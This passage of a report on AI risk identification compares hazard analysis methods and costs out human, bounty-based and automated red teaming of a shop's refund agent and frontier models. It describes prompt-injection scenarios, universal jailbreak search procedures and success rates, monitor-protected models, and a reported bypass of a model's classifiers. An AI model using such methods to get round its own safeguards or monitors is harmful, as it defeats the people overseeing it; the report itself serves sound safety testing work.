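Nobody would have thought to put this misunderstanding on a checklist, but an analyst can find it by going through the clerk's commands one at a time and asking what the clerk knows. The analysis also suggests repairs that don't involve changing the model. The summary could list the records that the agent opened, the approval button could stay disabled until the clerk has opened the delivery record, and the accountant could tell the clerk about confirmed frauds. A red team could then test the repairs by claiming a refund for a parcel that did arrive.

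### A controlled comparison

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared the three methods in an experiment at the University of Stuttgart, which they believed was the first of its kind. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock car brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots about other aircraft. The students had an hour's lecture on safety engineering, two hours' training in each method and then up to two hours to apply it. They had to write software safety requirements, which are rules the software must follow to keep people from getting hurt.

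The researchers measured each method's recall, which they defined as the number of requirements it produced divided by the number that all the methods together produced.

| | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Mean time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |
| Recall per hour | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Recall per hour, including two hours' training | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

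The last two rows are calculated from the first two. For example, the STPA figure is 0.443 ÷ (116/60) ≈ 0.23. STPA was the slowest method but also the most productive, taking 23% longer than FMEA and producing 36% more requirements. Including training time increases its lead, because all three methods took equally long to teach. The groups using STPA came close to the two-hour limit, so they might have found more with extra time.

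Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also sorted the requirements into types, such as missing inputs and wrong outputs. STPA's lead over FMEA was small on this measure: by the averages in their results table, STPA covered 70% of the types, FMEA 63% and FTA 40%.

True recall would be the share of all the requirements the system needs that a method finds, but nobody knows that total. The three averages reported as "recall" add up to exactly 1. That can happen if no two methods ever produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or if the total counted duplicates more than once. In either case, the figures measure each method's share of everything the students wrote down, so they can't establish whether STPA would have made the other two unnecessary.

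The experiment was also small, since each method's average comes from three group reports, one per system. The participants were students with little experience of safety analysis, and experienced professionals might do much better with FMEA. At least one person in the researchers' group was developing software for STPA, which may have affected how well the researchers taught it. They didn't weight the requirements by severity, and none of the three systems used AI.

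Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but it isn't independent because it comes from Leveson, who invented STPA. She and her colleagues applied the method to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the aviation industry's standard process had missed, especially ones involving software and people.

The experiment gives a team choosing between the methods a reason to try STPA if its people can spend two hours instead of an hour and a half, but it isn't strong enough evidence to justify abandoning an FMEA that already works.

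### Three AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon did apply STPA to AI, in three cases. Rismani carried out the analyses and the other two reviewed them.

The cases took very different amounts of effort. For a Dutch system that warns doctors when a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a published paper and a preliminary meeting with its developers provided most of the information. Studying a Canadian project to let an algorithm set the insulin doses in an artificial pancreas took monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months. For the last case, image generators that artists use to draw storyboards, Rismani interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15.

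If each of the eight meetings about insulin lasted an hour, together they took only 24 hours of the three participants' time. But they were spread over eight months, which is too long for a company that wants to launch next month. The paper doesn't report how many hours Rismani spent on the analysis itself, which included nine control diagrams.

In the sepsis case, the analysis exposed a problem that testing the model alone would have missed. The alarm could be accurate enough to pass an audit and still contribute to a death, because a doctor who doesn't understand why it went off might order the wrong test. The diagram also showed that it was unclear whether the doctor or the system was in charge. Officially the system only advises doctors, but if the hospital requires them to follow the alarm, the system in effect controls them.

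The image generators had a different weakness, in that the teams building them often use data that another group collected earlier and have no way to report problems back to that group. One scenario began with an analyst who had too little time to review the data before a launch. The researchers also found a type of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which a model gains new abilities through retraining or an update but its safeguards stay the same.

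These findings are plausible and useful, but the paper doesn't establish how often STPA produces them, because it doesn't report how many faults were confirmed or how many of the scenarios the developers already knew about. None of the cases involved an AI agent like the shop's. Rismani and colleagues expect the method to help with agents because it maps what people do and do not control. That seems reasonable for an agent with a narrow job, whose commands fit on one page, but an agent that can use any website would be much harder to diagram.

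In the earlier interviews, held at six companies in the summer of 2022, practitioners similarly doubted that either FMEA or STPA would work for a model with no defined purpose or with hundreds of purposes. Otherwise, they liked how both methods brought order to work that many of them were improvising. They valued STPA for starting with harm to people, but it was less familiar to them than FMEA, and they wanted proof that it worked before investing in it. One product manager described both methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

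These were first impressions. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre (FMEA) and a surgical technique (STPA) as examples, and then discussed it for ten minutes. The interviews are better evidence of what would stop a company from trying the methods than of what the methods find.

### The price in hours and training

The most common complaint about STPA is that it takes too much work. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, responds with the example of a pilot project at Google. Two engineers spent five months, part-time, looking for ways a Google service could become unreliable. Fixing the defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had been done earlier.

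If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took one person about five months of work, or roughly 800 hours. At $56.40 an hour, the average wage that California's regulator used for risk assessments, that comes to about $45,000, and Google's engineers earn more. Four major outages at Google would presumably cost far more than that. But the benefit was judged in hindsight, and it is easier to find the cause of an outage that has already happened. A fair test would count the outages that an analysis predicted in advance.

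Google's later experience partly answers this. In the USENIX article, its engineers report that each analysis now takes weeks of an engineer's time, and that they have found hundreds of scenarios before any led to an outage. They don't report how many of those scenarios would have occurred.

A small analysis can be much cheaper. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes one such analysis, of a programme for training staff in generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week for four months, or about 50 person-hours. At the same California wage, this would cost $2,820. For the shop, that falls between the $600 checklist and the $12,000 week of red teaming. The presenters called their results accurate but "not exhaustive".

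Mylius also suggests that a team can limit the work by pursuing only the loss it fears most and by reusing much of the diagram when the product changes. Another argument is that early repairs are cheap. Slides that Google engineers presented at SREcon (2025), a conference about keeping software services running, show that most faults enter during design but are found during testing or use, when they cost more to fix. The presenters called this a coarse picture. It fits the refund agent fairly well, since changing the wording of a summary costs almost nothing before launch, but afterwards the shop also has to recover the money.

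Finding people with the skill to use STPA is harder than finding the time for it. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks, and points out that companies can buy courses or hire experts. But in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes how the company struggled to train its own engineers. A two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control diagram. The hardest part was choosing the right level of detail. Google then offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. It filled up within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own systems.

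So a course alone is probably not enough. Holthaus stresses that beginners need guidance from someone experienced, and a small company doesn't have such a person. It would do better to hire a facilitator for a few sessions than to send its engineer away for three days. The shop does have an advantage over Google because its system is simple. Its diagram has four boxes, while a typical one at Google has 10 to 15. Holthaus describes a real diagram, also with only four boxes, that immediately revealed missing feedback.

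### Subjective choices and unproven faults

Two analysts can look at the same system and produce different results because they decide which losses count, where the system ends and which people to include. A shop owner who thinks only about theft may never list unfair refusals as a loss, and then none of the later steps will identify them. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their lists, which would help but also multiply the cost.

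Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best anyone can do when there is little data and the harm could be severe. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers numbers, because the numbers in an FMEA are judgements too. It is less convincing as a defence of any particular analysis, though readers can at least see which losses the analysts chose and object that one is missing.

A more serious weakness is that hazard analysis lists faults that could occur without showing that any of them do. The list can also become very long. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small system with 20 commands can have up to 80 unsafe commands, four for each command, and up to 320 scenarios, four for each unsafe command. The shop's diagram has five commands, so it can have up to 20 unsafe commands and 80 scenarios.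 At fifteen minutes per scenario, 80 scenarios would take 20 hours.

A scenario shouldn't count as a finding until someone has confirmed it. Otherwise the cost per distinct finding will look misleadingly low, because it takes only a few days to write eighty scenarios. Some are easy to confirm. The manager can ask the clerk what "eligible" means, or watch for an hour to see whether the clerk opens the delivery record. Others need a test on the running system. For example, whether hidden instructions can fool the agent depends on the model's internals, which a diagram doesn't show if it draws the agent as a single box.

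Koessler and Schuett "encourage" AI companies to use STPA, but this is the weakest of their three levels of recommendation. They also class STPA as a way to analyse risks rather than identify them, although it identified one in the shop.

### Letting a language model write the draft

Much of the work in STPA is repetitive, so a language model could do some of it. Mylius argues that STPA is well suited to this because it breaks the analysis into small tasks and leaves a record that people can check.

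Raeisdanaei and colleagues tried STPA with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They gave the model a control diagram of an aircraft's braking system from the STPA handbook, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe commands and 50 scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe commands as correct and useful, six as correct but useless and five as wrong. They rated 49 of the scenarios as correct and useful and none as wrong.

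The 98% score for the scenarios is hard to trust. The list of hazards that the model received included some from other examples in the handbook, such as a satellite that can't collect scientific data. The model wrote 22 of its 50 scenarios about these unrelated hazards, and the judges marked all 22 as correct and useful, even though they wouldn't help someone designing an aircraft's brakes. Counting those 22 as wrong lowers the score to 54%. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen the brake example in training.

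Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which found that about half of the output or less was correct. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably make fewer errors. But these studies measured how much of the output was correct, and someone looking for risks also needs to know how many were missed. To measure that, researchers could give a model and an experienced team the same new system and compare the risks they list.

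Even if the model's draft were flawless, people would still have to do the hardest part. In the experiment, humans supplied the losses, the hazards and the control diagram, and the model did only the last two steps. Google found it difficult to teach people to draw the diagram in two days. A newer model may be able to help with that too, but somebody still has to find out how the clerk really works before the diagram can be accurate.

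## Red teaming by people: experts, paid crowds and bounties

One row of the shop's checklist still needs a red team, and only a test of the running agent can confirm the scenarios from the shop's hazard analysis. Someone now has to write hostile emails and see what the agent does with them.

OpenAI has brought in outsiders for this kind of work since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe the process and call it "resource intensive", but they give no hours or prices. To see where the money goes, suppose the shop's $12,000 week buys 100 hours from a small firm at $120 an hour. The firm might divide them like this:

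| Step | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 6 | $720 |
| Choice of testers | 2 | $240 |
| Access | 4 | $480 |
| Instructions | 4 | $480 |
| Testing | 44 | $5,280 |
| Sorting of results | 20 | $2,400 |
| Reporting | 8 | $960 |
| Retest | 12 | $1,440 |

Attacking the agent takes less than half of the budget. The shop's own staff also have to give some of their time, which isn't on the bill.

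### From threat model to retest

A threat model sets out who might cause harm, by what route, and who would suffer. Ahmad and colleagues ask, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The shop might lose money to a thief who can send emails but can't log in to anything. A customer's new address might be exposed to a former partner who knows her order number. Each extra threat adds hours of testing, so it helps to know the business well enough to discard the unlikely ones. The clerk is probably better at this than the firm. At OpenAI, staff make the first selection because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts then widen or sharpen it.

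The threat model determines who should do the testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misinformation and biased images. Testers cost more when their knowledge is rarer, and few people both know a subject deeply and are good at drawing odd behaviour out of a model. Ahmad and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest. Testers often have their own research or businesses, and access to an unreleased model can give them an unfair advantage.

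Next, the customer decides which version the testers may use. An early model without safeguards shows the system's underlying capabilities, but it is harder to work with, and later changes may make the results obsolete. Testing the finished product is the most realistic option, but by then customers are using it too. The shop would do best to build a copy of the agent with invented orders and a payment service that moves no money. This takes time from an engineer who is usually busy getting the real agent ready.

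Testers can get more done in the same time when they have more access to the system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with red teams from the American and British governments' AI testing bodies. Anthropic showed them the scores from its classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for and block dangerous requests and answers. The testers could then refine their attacks instead of searching blindly. The shop could similarly share a log of every record the agent opens, which would cost almost nothing.

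Written instructions describe what the system does, which safeguards it has, which risks matter most and how testers should record what they find. OpenAI leaves them open-ended when looking for new risks and makes them more specific when testing known ones. Instructions cost little to produce, but writing good ones is difficult.

Testing itself takes the most hours, and many of them produce nothing. The clearest discovery that Ahmad and colleagues report involved GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation in a preset voice. Testers found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice when answering. OpenAI connected this to fraud and impersonation, added safeguards and built an automatic test for departures from the preset voice. A benchmark that checked only the words of each answer would have missed the problem. But volunteers having ordinary conversations with the model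 might have noticed it too, since the imitation was unintentional, so the discovery doesn't prove that OpenAI needed people playing attackers.

Somebody then has to sort the results. In the earlier shop example, the 60 successful attacks exposed 12 distinct faults. Sorting them at twenty minutes per attack takes the 20 hours shown in the table. The person sorting must also decide what counts as a fault. At OpenAI, staff check whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they have to write one or change how they want the model to behave.

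Reviewing the reported breaks can reverse a red team's result, as happened with Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, a contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get help with attacks on software that had publicly known flaws. It reported 11 candidate breaks of the safeguards. Anthropic read the records and concluded that its policy allowed the help the model gave in all 11 cases, one of which was a repair. Four of the sessions ended with a working attack, although Fable 5.1 hadn't produced it alone. Anthropic both wrote the policy and judged the cases, so a stricter reader might still count those four as breaks.

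Whoever does the sorting needs to understand the subject at least as well as the testers. Ahmad and colleagues expect this to get harder, because people need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is as models become more capable.

A severity scale makes the judging more consistent. Anthropic has drafted one for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could get hold of it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times worse than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other criteria. The shop could adapt this by asking how much a thief gains per email, whether the same email works on other orders, how much skill it takes,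 and how quickly other thieves would hear of it.

A useful report gives the exact input and output, the type of harm, and a severity rating with reasons. Reports are more expensive when a fault depends on a long conversation or on other software, because the tester has to record that too. It is hard to find testers who can write a report that lets an engineer reproduce the fault and a manager act on it. OpenAI also turns testers' records into automatic tests. After open-ended testing exposed gaps in DALL-E 3's safeguards, it had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' and used them to test later versions. The shop could add its 12 faults to its benchmark of 300 old emails. At five cents each, they would add 60 cents to every run.

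In the retest, the testers attack the repaired system again. They should vary their attacks, because a repair may stop one email but let through another that means the same thing. They should also check that honest customers still get their refunds. The cost depends mainly on the number of repairs. Getting the original testers back is often the hardest part, because they may have moved on to another client by the time the engineer has finished.

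### Three ways to buy human effort

A small team of experts charges for its time whether or not it finds anything. At the shop's rate of $120 an hour, Trajectory Labs' 74 hours would cost $8,880. Experts are worth the money when recognising a failure takes specialist knowledge. OpenAI, for example, had scientists assess how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. A layperson might not be able to tell a working protocol from one that only sounds right.

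A paid crowd provides many different testers at a lower hourly rate than experts, and it suits failures that anyone can recognise. The refund agent has plenty of those, since it is easy to see whether money has left the test account. The customer still has to recruit the workers, answer their questions and deal with many reports of the same fault.

An open contest or bug bounty pays for results instead of hours. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes Anthropic's 2025 offer of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. A universal jailbreak consistently gets past the safeguards across many forbidden requests. If a bounty pays only for success, testers who fail after a thousand hours of work receive no prize money, whereas paying them $120 an hour would cost the sponsor $120,000.

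But the sponsor still has to read what people send in. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announces a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Keeping one person on duty takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. The sponsor also has to decide which submissions deserve a prize, and has little control over where people look.

A bounty would be a poor first purchase for the shop because nobody there has time to read the submissions. The shop would probably get more for its money by hiring someone who knows payment fraud for a few days, then a small crowd to work on the test copy.

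### How the price of a success rises

Most companies don't publish how the cost of red teaming changes as a system improves, but an experiment at OpenAI gives unusually clear figures. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a version of GPT-5-Mini to follow the instructions of whoever has more authority when two instructions conflict. For example, if a developer tells the model to keep a PIN secret, it should refuse to reveal the PIN to a user who asks.

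The researchers then hired 127 remote workers across the United States to make the model fail. Their education ranged from high school to doctorates, and about half had a bachelor's degree. They attacked the original model, the trained version, and the trained version with a monitor that checked each answer and stopped violations. Each worker attempted several types of task, such as extracting a secret or making the model use a banned word.

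On top of their base pay, the workers competed for bounties. The prize for each combination of target and task type was $30 per worker assigned to it, split equally among those who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 workers and therefore a prize of $510, which a single winner would keep in full. This rewarded persistence on hard tasks and gave workers a reason to keep their methods to themselves.

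| Target | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks that succeeded | Success per attempt | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% | 67 |
| Trained version | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% | 250 |
| Trained version with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% | 500 |

The last column is one divided by the rounded success rate per attempt that Guo and colleagues published. Dividing the average number of attempts by the share of tasks that succeeded gives higher figures of about 91, 448 and 607, probably because the two calculations average the results differently. By either calculation, a success against the best-defended target took about seven times as many attempts as one against the original.

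The cost in money rose too. With $30 offered per task, the bounty money per successful task was about $83 for the original model, $256 for the trained version and $423 with the monitor, not counting the workers' base pay. If each attempt took two minutes and the workers earned $25.91 an hour, California's figure for office staff, wages per success would be $79 for the 91 attempts on the original model and $524 for the 607 attempts with the monitor. Adding the bounties brings the totals to $162 and $947. So a company that makes its system safer should expect its next round of red teaming to find less for the same money.

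The experiment is a limited guide to risk identification because the researchers chose the failures in advance and software checked whether each attack had worked. The workers were therefore finding new ways to cause known failures, and the cost of searching for unknown ones could rise at a different rate. The secrecy that the bounty encouraged makes sense for measuring how hard a system is to break, but it is less suited to finding distinct faults, since 17 people may each spend hours discovering the same one. The workers also made fewer attempts per task against the monitored version than the unmonitored one. They may have given up sooner, which would make the monitor look slightly better in the column for tasks that succeeded.

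### The bounty before Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but with extra classifiers for areas such as hacking and biology. When a classifier blocks a request, an older and weaker model answers instead.

Before the release, Anthropic ran a bug bounty on these safeguards. The bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", according to the launch statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. Outside red-teaming organisations then also tried and failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 concludes that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

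Almost immediately, people claimed to have got past the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon reported a method that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and on 12 June placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

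Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The work was routine for people who defend software, and the safeguards had blocked it only as a precaution. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that stops the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

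SecurityWeek covered another claim, from someone who goes by Pliny the Liberator. Kovacs reported that Anthropic examined the examples and replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them at all and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A third claim came from 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks from outside researchers and has a commercial interest in reporting a high number. Its *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reported that eleven jailbreaks from its existing catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of the release.

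All of these claims could be true without contradicting the bounty's result, because a method can get past the safeguards for one kind of request without being universal. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. The dispute is about how much narrow jailbreaks matter. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the Amazon method gave attackers little they didn't already have, and others can check it by running the same models. Its replies to the other claims are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has a stake in the answer.

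A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to report narrow ones, so the sponsor may first learn of them from the news. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security faults, where researchers can submit potential jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with hacking. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared version of its severity scale. If everyone had agreed on such a scale before June, the government and Anthropic might have settled how serious the Amazon report was without cutting off users' access to the model for almost three weeks.

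### How instructions and testers change the findings

In a 2026 experiment, Feffer and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions given to red teamers. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harm and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower with explicit definitions of harm (15.1%) than without them (18.7%). It was higher with short (18.0%) or long (19.2%) instructions than with medium-length ones (14.9%).

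More specific instructions raised the success rate for some harms but not for others. For harms to people's autonomy, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% as the instructions went from naming the general area to naming one particular harm. For psychological harms, it rose from 20.7% to 22.7%, with a dip to 16.0% in between. The type of harm affected success almost as much as the target model did. In Feffer and colleagues' statistical model, a typical change in the type of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change in the target model.

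These results need some caution because the instructions all came from five real templates. The examples and definitions belonged to particular templates, so something else about those templates could explain part of the difference. AI models carried out all the attacks, and people might respond differently to the instructions. The percentages also count successes instead of distinct faults, so a tester who imitates an example may succeed more often while finding fewer kinds of failure. The shop could guard against this by giving half its testers a brief with examples and the other half a single sentence asking them to make the agent do something the shop would regret.

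Evidence about the choice of testers is weaker and comes from individual cases, because the experiment used the same attacker throughout. Ahmad and colleagues report that GPT-4o's testers had a wide range of voices and accents, and that OpenAI used their recordings to check how well the model worked for different speakers, which it couldn't have done with recordings from a team with similar accents.

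*Organization Matters* describes two cases that show the limits of expertise. One tester said that colleagues who understood how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults along the same lines and became less creative. At another company, psychologists who helped design an AI therapy product could not substitute for its users. Their standard questionnaires worked well in a clinic, but people became confused or dissatisfied when an AI asked the same questions.

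These stories are a reason to mix insiders with outsiders and experts with ordinary users, but they don't measure how much a mixed team adds. A fair test would give clerks, security specialists and customers the same brief and number of hours, then count the distinct faults that only one group found.

### Pressure to find less

*Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. Eleven said red teaming starts after the developers have built the software, and four said it sometimes starts just before release. By then, acting on a serious finding requires expensive changes and delays the launch, so the people who receive it have a reason to dismiss it.

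On the fifth day of one red-teaming exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team showed that it could interrupt the sensors behind a weather prediction system and create false disaster warnings. Its leaders at first thought the warnings might be good for publicity. Later they were furious and ordered the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the weakness.

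Testers often lack the standing to resist pressure. One project set six junior testers against seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Narrow assignments have a similar effect even when no one applies pressure. One expert received an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and had to check whether a chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said her company's aim in such compliance work was to avoid being the worst in its industry, and that it was content to be second worst because regulators would go after someone else.

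The study is small and recruited some participants through other participants, and more than half of the testers had less than a year's experience. It therefore can't establish how common these pressures are, in China or elsewhere. But the incentive behind them exists wherever the person who pays for the test also has to meet the launch date.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that red teaming needs externally set thresholds and a way to hold people accountable for the risks it uncovers. A small company can do a modest version of this by deciding before the test which findings would delay the launch. The shop's manager might sign a statement that the agent won't go live if any email from a stranger can make it pay out, which would make it much harder to argue later that $90 doesn't matter.

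### What testers pay

Red teamers read and sometimes view the worst material a system can produce. Most companies studied in *Organization Matters* offered them no formal psychological support. One tester's company gave some guidance in meetings but left people responsible for their own mental health. Colleagues supported each other informally, and one felt guilty for adding to the others' distress. People found images and video especially hard, along with long sessions of labelling harmful content to train automatic filters.

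The burden also fell unevenly. At one company, men at first did most of the work on AI-generated pornography. Some complained that it affected their lives outside work and moved to other tasks or left. Managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, and warn that the harm can be worse for people from marginalised groups. One company in the interviews went further than most by offering an in-person conversation and arranging for a counsellor to follow up when someone testing its AI therapy product showed signs of distress.

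The budget should cover this kind of protection. If testers look at graphic material for no more than two hours a day, 40 hours of testing takes one person four weeks instead of one. Using software to write the attacks reduces the exposure but doesn't end it, because people still have to check the results. Feffer and colleagues had AI models do all the attacking and still ended up reading accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. The shop's testers will face milder material, mostly invented theft and some abusive emails, but a company testing an image generator or a companion chatbot should ask for a quote that lists the cost of support separately.

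### Signs of a poor exercise

A vague scope is the easiest sign to spot. A report might describe "extensive adversarial testing" without identifying the version tested, the harms the testers looked for or what they could see. Ahmad and colleagues list details that a developer might disclose, including which version people tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and the examples that influenced decisions. A customer can ask for these details before signing the contract. For the refund agent, they should also include whether the testers worked on the agent with its order database and payment service or only chatted with the model behind it.

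Many duplicate findings are another warning sign. A customer can check for them by asking which repair would fix each finding. If a single change to the agent's login fixes 40 of the 60 entries, those 40 are one fault. Some repetition is useful because it shows that an attack works reliably. But if everything from Wednesday onwards repeats the findings from Monday and Tuesday, the testers may all be using the same approach, and the shop would have done better to bring in someone new for the second half of the week.

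The retest is the most expensive step to omit, and customers often agree to omit it because it is the last item on the bill. Omitting it would save the shop $1,440, but the shop would then have spent $10,560 to learn about twelve faults without knowing whether it had fixed any of them.

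## Automated red teaming and what it saves

Testing takes 44 of the 100 hours in the shop's week of red teaming and accounts for $5,280 of the $12,000 bill. Automated red teaming uses software to do this testing. Even if the software were free, the shop would still pay $6,720 for everything else, from the threat model to the retest, so automating the attacks alone can't cut the bill by more than 44%. The shop saves more by reusing the attacks, because it can run them again after every repair for little more than the price of the computing.

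### The loop

An attacking program, usually a language model, writes an input such as an email asking for a refund. The software sends it to the test copy of the agent and records what the agent writes and does. A scorer then decides whether the attack worked. For a theft, a few lines of code can check whether money left the test account, but deciding whether an answer is dangerous usually takes another language model. The attacking program uses the score to revise the input and tries again, until it succeeds or the budget runs out.

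Some tools try many different inputs without revising them, which can work better. In slides for *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a comparison of attack methods, attacks that used the target's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time against GPT-4, compared with 45.0% for independent attempts. Against GPT-5.1, independent attempts did better, succeeding 50.9% of the time, compared with 26.8% for attacks that used the replies. According to the presenters, feedback helps only if a refusal contains useful information.

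People still have to choose the goals. If the software is set up to make the agent pay a stranger, it can send ten thousand emails without revealing anything about how the agent treats customers who write in dialect. People also have to read some answers themselves to check the scorer's verdicts, and decide how much each successful attack matters.

Developers differ in how urgently they treat reports of jailbreaks. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalls reporting a serious jailbreak to one developer and being told that a fix wasn't on its roadmap. Another developer treated the same kind of result as its top priority.

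The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a common scale for grading jailbreaks that help with hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The scale covers much the same four qualities as Anthropic's draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI finished running the same attacks on the leading models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains that the researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and used a program to combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. One experienced red teamer assembled another 500 by hand. The researchers also prepared 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and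 hacking.

Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 queries per model, so the researchers filtered the attacks in stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, which took only 60,000 queries per model. If an attack worked on at least half of those requests, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it passed again, they tried it on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests counted as a universal jailbreak.

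One attack can be universal in several domains, so the totals below count each attack once, not once per domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

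The average is the amount spent on the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so total spending was about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. These figures cover the fees for using the models but not the work of building the tools. One month of an engineer's time, at the shop's rate of $120 an hour, would add $19,200.

Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker with the same tools would pay to find one reliable jailbreak in a chosen domain. The estimates run from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology, where the random search found none. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for hacking with Grok, while the technical estimate for the same domain is $206. The $24 figure appears to be a plain average. The $206 estimate includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and accounts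 for many of the successes being near-copies of one another.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI puts the cost above $14,200. It didn't spend that sum on either model and then give up. The figure is a statistical lower bound, based on the same reasoning as the shop's 300 old emails. If one random attack in 333 were universal, the chance of 1,000 attacks all failing would be

(1 − 1/333)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

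so the researchers can be about 95% confident that successes are rarer than that, and they price the search accordingly. The exact sum deserves less trust than the reasoning. It is the same for all four models in biology, although their fees differ. It also stays the same for an attacker who skips the cheap first stage and puts every attack through 103 queries instead of eight. The safest reading is that these two models cost far more to break than Gemini.

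Even that applies only to the kind of attack FAR.AI used. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a test of 15 models, suggests how much difference adapting can make. Single messages succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.74% of the time, while attacks over several turns succeeded 24.68% of the time. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2.19% and 11.16%. Three Amazon models, however, were easier to break with one message.

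### What one expert added

The expert made half as many attacks as random search but found about six times as many jailbreaks on Grok and 13 times as many on Gemini. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the rates were 46% and 1.8%.

The expert's time probably saved more money than it cost. Suppose the 500 attacks took a week to put together, at a cost of $4,800, and running them cost three times as much as the random search because more of them reached the expensive final stage. Each jailbreak would then cost about $41 on Grok and $86 on Gemini, compared with $58 and $278 for the random search.

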